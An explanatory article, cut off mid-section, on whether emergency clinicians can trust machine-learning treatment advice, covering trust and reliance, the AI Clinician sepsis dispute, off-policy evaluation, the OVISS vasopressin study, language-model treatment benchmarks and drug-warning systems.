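# Can clinicians trust machine-learning treatment recommendations in an emergency?

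## What kinds of treatment advice can software give, and what would make it trustworthy?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or advice about a particular patient. Early systems applied rules that experts had drawn from published evidence. Many newer ones use machine learning to find patterns in the records of past patients and apply them to the current patient. Emergency departments and intensive care units have a particular interest in such software because their staff must choose treatments quickly and with incomplete information. However, their staff also have little time to check whether a suggestion is good.

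In an invented case, a 67-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of heart failure arrives in septic shock, a state in which the body's response to an infection lowers blood pressure so far that organs begin to fail. His blood pressure is 78/42 even after two litres of fluid through a drip. More fluid might raise the pressure, or it might flood his lungs because his heart pumps poorly. A vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, would also raise the pressure, but too much can cut off blood to the gut and fingers. His doctor has to choose both doses within minutes.

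### Five forms of advice

Software could help her in at least five ways, which differ in how much of the decision they leave to her.

| Form of advice | What the screen might show | What the doctor still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | The falling blood pressure, the two litres of fluid and the heart failure, together on one display | What the data mean and what to do |
| Descriptive flag | "High risk of death" | Whether to change the treatment, and how |
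| Treatment warning | "Avoid another litre of fluid" | Which of the other treatments to give |
| Ranked options | Three combinations of fluid and vasopressor, in order of expected survival | Which combination suits this man |
| Prescriptive recommendation | "Give 250 ml of fluid and start noradrenaline at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute" | Whether to accept |

Real systems mix these forms. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, designed two displays for teams treating badly injured children. One only gathered and highlighted the patient's data, and the other added a recommendation about blood transfusion or brain surgery. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, describe an alert that prompts the clinician to switch from ordinary saline to another type of drip fluid when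 an infected patient might be more likely to survive on it. Because there are only two fluids to choose from, the alert both warns against saline and recommends the alternative. A warning against one treatment preserves the doctor's choice only when several reasonable treatments remain.

Studies often use the word "alert" for both descriptive flags and treatment warnings, which look alike on a screen but mean different things. A flag such as "high risk of death" describes the patient, and it may be true whatever the doctor does next. A warning such as "avoid another litre" implies that the patient would fare worse with the litre than without it. Researchers can check a flag by counting how many flagged patients die. To check a warning, they need to know what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment, which no record contains.

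A flag also doesn't settle how to treat the patient. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine software that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups could say they put safety first.

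This blurring makes surveys of clinicians harder to interpret. Darla and colleagues asked 57 staff, most of them from intensive care and emergency medicine, whether they would trust AI recommendations. 75% said they would for a stable ward patient, and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. The questions varied the patient's condition but not the form of the advice, so the lower figure could reflect unease about a flag, a warning or a dose. A follow-up with five clinicians suggests that trust may also depend on the decision being made. Working through a septic shock case, they were sceptical of software for the first fluids and for a straightforward choice of antibiotic. They were more receptive to it for later fluids and the choice of vasopressor, often on condition that they trusted the data.

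### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. This attitude differs from reliance, which is behaviour. A doctor may trust a system but have no time to open it, or distrust it but follow it because hospital policy requires it. The paper gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

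Advice is trustworthy when something about it justifies relying on it, whether or not the person receiving it trusts it. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18 experts agreed that hospitals and developers should promote only warranted trust. The experts advise institutions to focus on using these tools in a trustworthy manner rather than on raising trust, because good marketing can raise trust in a bad product.

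Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses that this requires people to tell right advice from wrong, and that those who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well but are merely complying. Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor receives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong.

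| | Doctor follows | Doctor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

She accepted 90% of the advice, which a hospital might report as a success. But she accepted right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, so her decisions were unrelated to the quality of the advice. Even if she chose the right treatment every time she rejected wrong advice, a generous assumption given how many doses she could choose from, she treated 74 patients correctly, compared with 80 if she had accepted all 100 suggestions. On the same assumption, a colleague who also accepts 90 suggestions, 78 right and 12 wrong, treats 86 patients correctly.

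An odds ratio expresses the difference between them in one number. The odds of an event are how often it happens divided by how often it does not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. The first doctor's odds of following advice are 72 to 8 when it is right and 18 to 2 when it is wrong. Both equal 9, so her odds ratio is 1, which means no discrimination between right and wrong advice. Her colleague's odds are 39 for right advice and 1.5 for wrong advice, a ratio of 26.

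Figures like these come with a confidence interval, a range that shows how precisely a study has estimated a number. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. When Darla and colleagues compared clinicians with and without experience of AI, the odds ratio for trusting it with a stable patient was 0.79, with an interval from 0.23 to 2.69, so experience might be associated with much less trust or much more.

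The first doctor's pattern appears in real data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice that was right in 75% of trials. Between the first condition and the last, which had a richer interface, the share of trials in which people followed correct advice rose from 50.8% to 58.0%. The share in which they followed wrong advice also rose, from 14.1% to 16.1%, and the share in which they rejected wrong advice fell from 10.9% to 8.9%. Overall, people handled the advice correctly, by following it when it was right or rejecting it when it was wrong, in 61.7% of trials in the first condition and 66.9% in the last, still below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of it.

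The table is harder to fill in at a real bedside. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that two cases may look identical to the person deciding, even though the advice is right in one and wrong in the other. The table then rates the same conduct as good in one case and bad in the other. The paper proposes calling reliance appropriate when the person had reason to expect the software to do better than they would. That seems a fairer way to judge a doctor, though it doesn't measure how many patients got the wrong dose. The table also omits what the doctor would have done alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) addresses this by comparing each person's decisions before and after the advice, but few doctors facing septic shock would stop to write down a provisional dose.

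Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. A doctor who follows bad advice may make an error of commission, which is doing something harmful, such as giving the man a litre of fluid that his heart cannot handle. Errors of omission, which are failures to do something needed, can happen when a doctor waits for a prompt, such as leaving the vasopressor too low because no alert appeared. If the software only gives warnings, a doctor who gets used to them may take silence as approval, even though the developers may never have had the data to detect that particular danger.

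### What trustworthy advice would need

Above all, patients should do better when doctors follow the advice than when doctors decide without it. A program can predict a death correctly and still recommend the wrong dose, so accurate predictions are not enough. Good average results are not enough either, because they can hide worse results for some groups. Starke and colleagues discuss an American program for allocating care that used past health costs as a proxy for medical need, and so gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients.

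The advice should also have known limits. If the developers had records of very few patients with heart failure, the doctor needs to know that before her shift begins. Any probability on the screen should match how often the event happens, so that about one in five patients with a stated risk of 20% has it. The doctor also needs to be able to check the basis for the advice in the time available. She can confirm in seconds that the program has counted the two litres of fluid, but she doesn't have time in this emergency to read through forty weighted variables. Finally, somebody has to be responsible for keeping the program up to date and for explaining what happened if the man dies.

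Official bodies have drawn up longer lists. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* cites guidance from the European Commission's expert group and the World Health Organization, along with FUTURE-AI, an initiative whose principles include fairness, traceability and robustness. The paper also warns that meeting technical criteria cannot by itself guarantee trustworthy AI.

### Reliability or reasons?

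Philosophers and clinicians disagree about how much a doctor has to understand about the software. Many machine-learning systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs, but nobody, including the designers, can follow the steps in between.

Durán and Jongsma think medical staff are justified in believing a black box's output, such as a chemotherapy dose, if the process behind it has been shown to yield trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the program: tests against known answers and experimental data, checks that a result is not an artefact of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They doubt that an explanation could justify the belief instead, because a second program that explains the first is itself opaque, and someone would have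 to show that it represents the first one faithfully. Medicine has also long managed without explanations. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) repeats the common example that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that software, unlike aspirin, may not work the same way every year. They imagine a program that learns to expect severe cancer in a district with a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the program keeps overdiagnosing, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have done harm. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would expose the overtreatment. This is more a demand for better and more recent proof of reliability than a case against it. Their deeper objection is that a treatment recommendation may contain a judgement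 about, for example, how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient can find in a black box.

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) uses a hypothetical emergency to argue that software should give reasons for its advice. A 58-year-old woman arrives lethargic and mildly confused. A triage program rates her at low risk of deterioration from sepsis, staff delay a senior review, and hours later she is in septic shock. The program gave heavy weight to a fast heart rate, but she had been taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Afterwards the clinicians cannot work out why it discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works. Ibrahim and Hudson accept that medicine is full of uncertainty, but they object to software whose design makes it impossible to give the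 patient an explanation after harm. They object more strongly when the stakes are higher. They say a meaningful explanation covers the clinical features that drove the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the known error rates for similar patients.

Such error rates are evidence of reliability, and they might have protected this woman. If the developers had tested the program on people taking beta-blockers, they could have found the fault before she arrived. A plain statement that her score was low because her heart rate was normal might also have saved her, if someone had read it and remembered that she took beta-blockers.

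The case for giving reasons is strongest when doctor and software disagree. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, call this the reconciliation problem, because a clinician without access to the software's reasoning cannot rationally resolve the conflict. Suppose the man with pneumonia has been vomiting for two days, so his doctor wants to give more fluid, but the software warns against it. The doctor cannot tell from a success rate of 85% across all patients whether the software had any information about the vomiting. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring add that even an approximate explanation can help, much as doctors make use of a colleague's imperfect account of her own thinking.

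Insisting on understandable systems may mean accepting less accurate advice, and some critics call the preference a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and the black box's accuracy won't help patients if doctors don't use it.

When a hospital decides whether to install a system for urgent treatment, reliability should matter more than explanations, because no explanation can show that patients live longer. Reliability helps less at the bedside, where the doctor must decide whether this patient is an exception. There, the system's reasons are worth reading only if she can check them in seconds and they help her catch bad advice. Mastrianni and colleagues note that experiments on this have given mixed results.

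## How does a system learn which treatment to recommend, and how good is its advice?

The best-known program for recommending urgent treatment is the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). The program is now dated, but researchers still use versions of its method, and the dispute over its results shows why it is hard to learn good doses from patient records.

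### From patient records to a dose

The system learns through offline reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when the results are good, and adjusts its choices to get more reward. A program cannot be allowed to experiment on patients in shock, so the offline version learns only from records of what doctors have already done.

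Komorowski and colleagues cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. Each block held 48 items, such as blood pressure, blood tests, age and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar blocks, called states. The man with pneumonia would belong to the state whose past patients most resembled him, and four hours later he might be in another.

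They then divided each treatment into five levels, one for no treatment and four for increasing doses. The vasopressor doses below are in micrograms of noradrenaline, or the equivalent in another drug, per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Level | Fluid over four hours | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1–50 ml | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 ml | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 ml | 0.22–0.45 |
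| 5 | Over 530 ml | Over 0.45 |

Any fluid level can be combined with any vasopressor level, which makes 25 possible treatments. The highest levels cover wide ranges of doses, so one more litre of fluid and three more litres count as the same level, although the difference could be fatal for a man with a weak heart.

The reward came only at the end of each record: +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Raising the blood pressure earned nothing in itself. For every combination of state and treatment, the researchers counted which states patients moved to next, leaving out moves that they saw fewer than five times. From these counts the program could calculate the value of each treatment, meaning the reward to expect from giving it now and the recommended treatments afterwards:

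value of a treatment = sum over all possible next states of: probability of that state × (reward on reaching it + 0.99 × value of that state)

The factor of 0.99 makes distant rewards count slightly less than near ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients in the man's state move either to a stable state worth 70 or to a worse one worth −20. After a lot of fluid and no vasopressor, 45% become stable, which gives this treatment a value of 0.99 × (0.45 × 70 − 0.55 × 20), or about 20. After a little fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor, 60% become stable, and the value is about 34. The program recommends the second treatment. But the 70 and the −20 depend on later treatment, so the program starts with a random treatment for each state, calculates all the values, switches each state to its best treatment, and repeats the calculation until nothing changes. Researchers call the resulting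 list of treatments, one for each state, a policy.

The AI Clinician's policy used less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. In a separate set of 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Ignoring the small discount for distant rewards, a value of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who died in hospital in those units. Halving deaths from sepsis by adjusting two treatments would be an astonishing result, and no doctor had yet followed the policy's advice.

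### Why the records can mislead

Records show what happened after the treatment a patient got, but not what would have happened with the other 24 options. We can't learn this by comparing patients who got different treatments, because doctors give more drugs to sicker people, who are also more likely to die (a problem called confounding). In the invented figures below, a higher dose of vasopressor helps everyone.

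| | Higher dose | Lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Less sick patients | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| Sicker patients | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 died (33%) | 18 of 100 died (18%) |

The higher dose saves lives in both rows, but anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that it nearly doubles the death rate.

Sorting patients into states lets the program compare treatments among similar patients, but this solves the problem only if the patients in a state are alike in everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. A doctor may raise the dose because the man's skin looks mottled, or because he seems sicker than his measurements indicate, and the record may contain neither reason. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points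 out that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every such factor, so somebody who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

They also showed how much the advice can depend on arbitrary technical choices. Using sepsis records from the same Boston database, they clustered patients into 100 states and derived a policy. They repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies recommended the same dose as the original for about 26% of decisions. With 200 states, agreement fell to about 14%.

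A standard algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes no clinical sense. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so every common treatment had a poor record. Hardly any had gone untreated, so the data contained little evidence against doing nothing. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes how, in severely ill patients generally, common treatments have consistently low rewards, while rare ones can have high values based on unreliable estimates.

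### Testing advice that nobody followed

The safest way to test a policy before using it is off-policy evaluation, which means looking for past patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. There are surprisingly few such patients.

Suppose each patient needs five treatment decisions, and at each one the doctor has a 0.3 probability of choosing the recommended treatment. The probability that all five match is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243. Out of 10,000 patients, about 24 would receive the recommended treatment from start to finish.

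Importance sampling, the usual technique, gives each patient a weight. At each step, it divides the policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient got by the doctors' probability of choosing it, then multiplies these ratios together to get the weight. If the policy allows only one treatment in each state, a single mismatch makes the weight zero. Each of the 24 matching patients has a weight of (1 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 412, and so stands in for about 412 people. If five of them died, the estimated death rate would be 21%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 40%, which is too wide to tell a much better policy from a much worse one. In a longer illness with 13 decisions, a full match would occur about once in six million patients.

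Gottesman and colleagues found the same thing in real data. On average, 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test set had any weight under the learned policy. These patients had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

The patients whose treatment matches a policy can also bias the result. Under one version of importance sampling, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than all the others, because the only patients whose treatment matched it were those who had needed neither, and they were likely to survive anyway.

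For the test, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the AI Clinician would choose its recommended treatment 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but if the other 24 treatments share that 1% equally, a single treatment that differs from the recommendation still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of more than 2,000, other things being equal. They also checked whether the result held under different models of the doctors' behaviour, and the program was clearly ahead in 66.4% of those runs.

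Their other main evidence was that patients died least often when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones. On a graph, deaths rise on either side of a perfect match, forming a U. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and got similar U shapes. Sicker patients receive bigger doses, so patients whose doses are far from the recommended ones die more often, almost regardless of which policy makes the recommendations. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who helped develop the AI Clinician, also co-wrote the paper with Gottesman.

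### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In the published results, giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors' treatment across most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski and colleagues had built. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the scoring. They argued that importance sampling rewarded the program for easy decisions, such as leaving a stable patient alone. When a very sick patient died despite good care, the death lowered the doctors' score but hardly affected the program's score if the program would have acted differently. A good average score could therefore hide poor advice for the sickest patients. A later study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*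 (2026), compared the estimated value of a model's advice with that of doctors' treatment, both overall and separately for cases of different complexity.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour blocks, because vasopressors work almost at once. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor starts the drug, so the block's summary may show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor. A program could learn from this to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. The researchers also thought it was a mistake to reward only survival, because the program then has no direct way to learn how the drugs affect blood pressure.

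They built their own version, which divided time into one-hour blocks and used data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. One patient's mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) stayed below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period, and their program recommended no treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proved nothing. The patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests that the case was unusual. Komorowski and colleagues defended the survival reward by citing trials in which improving a short-term measurement, such as urine output or oxygen levels, reduced survival.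 They conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" but called it a compromise with the available data.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the figure for giving no drugs came from the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained their program's score. If it did, they argued, the program would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the program had not simply learned to do nothing, but the 84.5 could still be inaccurate, because the estimate depended heavily on the patients whose doctors happened to agree with the program. To address this concern, they noted that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less, so there is very little data for testing those recommendations.

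Both sides agreed that the program should not yet guide treatment. Komorowski and colleagues described it as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reported that a prospective evaluation was under way and noted that sepsis dosing has no gold standard for judging whether a dose is right.

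### A narrower question: when to start vasopressin

Later work addressed a narrower problem, when to add vasopressin. Doctors can add this hormone when noradrenaline, the usual first vasopressor, isn't raising blood pressure enough. Guidelines recommend adding it when the noradrenaline dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, but the best time is uncertain.

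*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time to start vasopressin. The study, known as OVISS, derived a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals. Its design addresses several criticisms of the AI Clinician. The program made one yes-or-no decision an hour instead of choosing among 25 treatments every four hours, and its reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, noradrenaline dose and lactate, a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

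| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median noradrenaline dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |

After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were lower when doctors' treatment matched the rule's recommendation (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing kidney support were about half as high. Importance sampling also favoured the rule. These data are much better than those used for the AI Clinician, but they still come from records. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 338 started it in the hour the rule recommended.

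To assess confounding, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away. It was 1.46, meaning that a factor associated with increases of about 46% in both could be enough. A factor that strong is plausible in septic shock. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, and either could affect both treatment and survival.

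The researchers also tested whether following the rule was associated with deaths falling in odd or even time blocks, a link that should not exist. They found no significant association, which is reassuring, but the odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so the test could have missed a false association as large as the apparent benefit. Other checks weakened the main result. When the researchers changed the discount for later rewards from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and the interval included 1. The benefit also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour blocks or gave each part of the reward equal weight.

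Randomised trials make the size of the benefit in OVISS harder to believe. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, cites pooled trial results in which vasopressin-type drugs cut the risk of death by about 5%, with an interval that included the possibility of no benefit. The guide advises caution because OVISS found a larger reduction. However, those trials did not use the OVISS rule, and the guide notes that some earlier studies support the idea that timing matters. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

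*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a trial that compares starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute with waiting until 0.4. Hospitals switch between the two strategies, and doctors may depart from either for a particular patient. The trial can show whether starting earlier helps on average, but not whether a program that weighs time, organ function and lactate chooses better than a fixed threshold. Testing that would require a trial of the program's rule.

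Another proposal is to ask clinicians whether the advice looks human. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) describes a "Clinician Turing Test" for a program that advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung failure. In the planned study, 350 critical care clinicians will each read nine cases, with a treatment plan from either the program or the patient's real doctors, and guess which source it came from. The researchers expected results in 2026. Clinicians would probably recognize a plan with a bizarre dose as the program's, so the test could catch obvious dangers with little effort. But a program could pass while copying doctors' mistakes, or fail because its advice improved on their usual practice.

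### Advice from language models

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, then train them further to answer questions helpfully. A doctor or the hospital's software sends the model a description of the patient and a request for treatment advice. The model writes its answer piece by piece, using what it has learned about which words tend to follow others, whereas the AI Clinician looks up a survival value for each dose. The language model's advice draws on whatever guidelines, papers and case reports were in its training text, and on the information in the request. Some products also search a medical library first and add the relevant passages to the request.

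This approach can use knowledge from randomised trials, which records alone don't provide. It can also introduce errors of its own, such as false statements about the patient, which researchers call hallucinations, or important omissions.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, tested a language model's treatment advice for ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks the blood supply to part of the brain. The model had to recommend a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to pull the clot out, or standard medical treatment, or else answer that the patient had no such stroke. The software first requested a summary of the case, then took the model through four diagnostic steps that clinicians had drawn from guidelines before it gave its answer.

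On the pooled cases, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the study, from 68.5% to 83.0%. The diagnostic steps and the fixed choice of answers helped most, while the summary added less than one percentage point. Across the models, the share of cases with a hallucination fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 10.9% and 14.7%. Yan and colleagues think such rates may be acceptable for decision support if a physician makes the final choice. This safeguard depends on the physician noticing the errors, and omissions are hard to notice in a hurry.

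They also randomly assigned 12 physicians to review 161 new patients with or without the model's advice. The physicians chose the right treatment in 73.1% of decisions without it and 88.6% with it. Junior doctors who were not stroke specialists improved most, from 60.0% to 84.6%, while the gain for experts was not statistically significant. A choice counted as right if it matched the decision of a team of specialists, regardless of the patient's recovery.

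The 73.1% accuracy should be compared with the 70% that someone would have achieved by recommending standard medical treatment every time, since 112 of the 161 patients received it. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the patients who needed a clot removed or dissolved were identified. A rise in accuracy also doesn't show how often doctors followed the model when it was wrong. The study used written cases and excluded patients with incomplete information or another urgent condition, who are common in emergency departments.

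*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents NOHARM, a benchmark that measures harm instead of accuracy. It consists of 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists in ten fields. The researchers listed a total of 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Physicians rated how much harm would result from taking each inappropriate action or omitting each appropriate one. An error counted as severe only if all the raters agreed.

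Wu and colleagues tested 31 language models. The worst gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. No patient received the advice, so these figures are judgements of the harm it could have caused. A comparison program that offered only reassurance had the potential for severe harm in about 29% of cases. On a subset of 30 cases, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher for safety than ten internal medicine physicians who worked without AI.

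The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe those now in use. Wu and colleagues keep a public leaderboard that accepts newer models, but these may not be safer. Among the models they tested, release date didn't predict safety, and Gemini 3 Pro, the latest at the time, had a middling safety score among models from companies other than OpenAI. Safety improved when other models reviewed and revised the advice, with the best teams of three scoring 8.0 points higher than the best single models. The cases came from outpatient care and most weren't urgent, so the results may not apply to septic shock or stroke.

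Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. The models that made the fewest doubtful recommendations were not the safest, because they left out too much that patients needed. Telling a model to be cautious can therefore make its advice more dangerous. A program that learned only which treatments to avoid could prevent some wrong treatments, but it would not remind a doctor of a test or drug she had forgotten.

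## How does a system learn which treatments to warn against?

The oldest treatment warnings involve no learning. Experts list dangers, such as giving penicillin to someone who is allergic to it, and the software checks each new order against the list. These lists cover allergies, harmful drug interactions, and contraindications, which are conditions that make a treatment unsafe for a particular patient. Newer systems learn from hospital records, either by spotting unusual prescriptions or by identifying which treatments tend to precede a death.

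### Warnings from established knowledge

Written rules suit emergencies well because a doctor can read "allergic to penicillin" in a second and check it against the chart. A rule can also cover a danger that rarely appears in the records because doctors already avoid it.

Rules can address too little treatment as well as too much. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses both kinds to score software's advice on sepsis. A plan counts as extreme underdosing if it gives no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient whose mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg. It counts as extreme overdosing if it gives a high dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure is already too high. The man with pneumonia, whose blood pressure is 78/42, has a mean of about 54, so a plan to watch and wait would break the underdosing rule. Such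 rules catch gross errors, but they don't help his doctor judge whether another half-litre of fluid would flood his lungs.

Experts also disagree about what belongs on a list. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compared three databases used in Switzerland, which together listed 2,496 interactions for six blood-thinning drugs. Only 13.2% appeared in all three, and 63.8% appeared in just one. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found a similar overlap of 18.9%, and 110 interactions that were rated mild in one database and severe in another. Two hospitals could therefore give different warnings about the same patient and the same drugs.

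Developers sometimes combine written rules with a program that learns which treatment to recommend. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that developers should not rely only on large penalties to rule out treatments a patient must never receive, because the program can still recommend one if its expected benefits outweigh the penalty. For example, a program that loses 50 points for giving a drug to an allergic patient but expects to gain 60 from the drug's benefits will recommend it. A separate rule that removes the drug from the options beforehand would prevent this.

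### Warnings from unusual prescriptions

According to *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, most rule-based systems catch only the errors they were programmed to detect, and may raise too many false alarms. Rules are also hard to write when good information is missing, as with children's doses that don't appear on a drug's label.

One alternative is anomaly detection, in which software learns from past records how likely each prescription is for a given kind of patient and flags new prescriptions that are very unlikely. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes a study of MedAware, a commercial system that works this way. Reviewers judged about three-quarters of its alerts valid and a little over half of all its alerts clinically useful.

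Later results look better. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based system, and that they were five times more clinically relevant. In a study at two Boston centres, the existing system would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) combined rules with machine learning in a system for reviewing prescriptions and tested it on outside data.

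Anomaly detection learns what doctors usually do, which may differ from what helps patients. An unusual dose may be right for an unusual patient. If most doctors gave too much fluid in septic shock, another litre would look normal and the software would raise no alert. To find a common mistake, a system has to learn from what happened to the patients.

### Learning from deaths

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) proposed Dead-end Discovery, a method that looks for treatments that lead to a medical dead-end, a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. In MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Killian compares this to driving, where a driver enters a dead end on turning into the road, long before reaching the end of it. A patient may likewise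 enter a medical dead-end many hours before dying, so the treatment that led to it may not be the last one given.

The method uses offline reinforcement learning, as the AI Clinician does, but with a different reward. The program receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 for everything else, including survival. It doesn't discount later rewards, so a death counts the same whether it comes in four hours or three days.

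These choices make the value of a treatment equal to the probability of death with a minus sign. Each patient's rewards add up to −1 or 0, so if 30 of 100 patients die after a treatment, the average is −0.30. With the AI Clinician's discount of 0.99 per step, a death ten steps further away would count about 10% less, and the average would no longer correspond to a probability.

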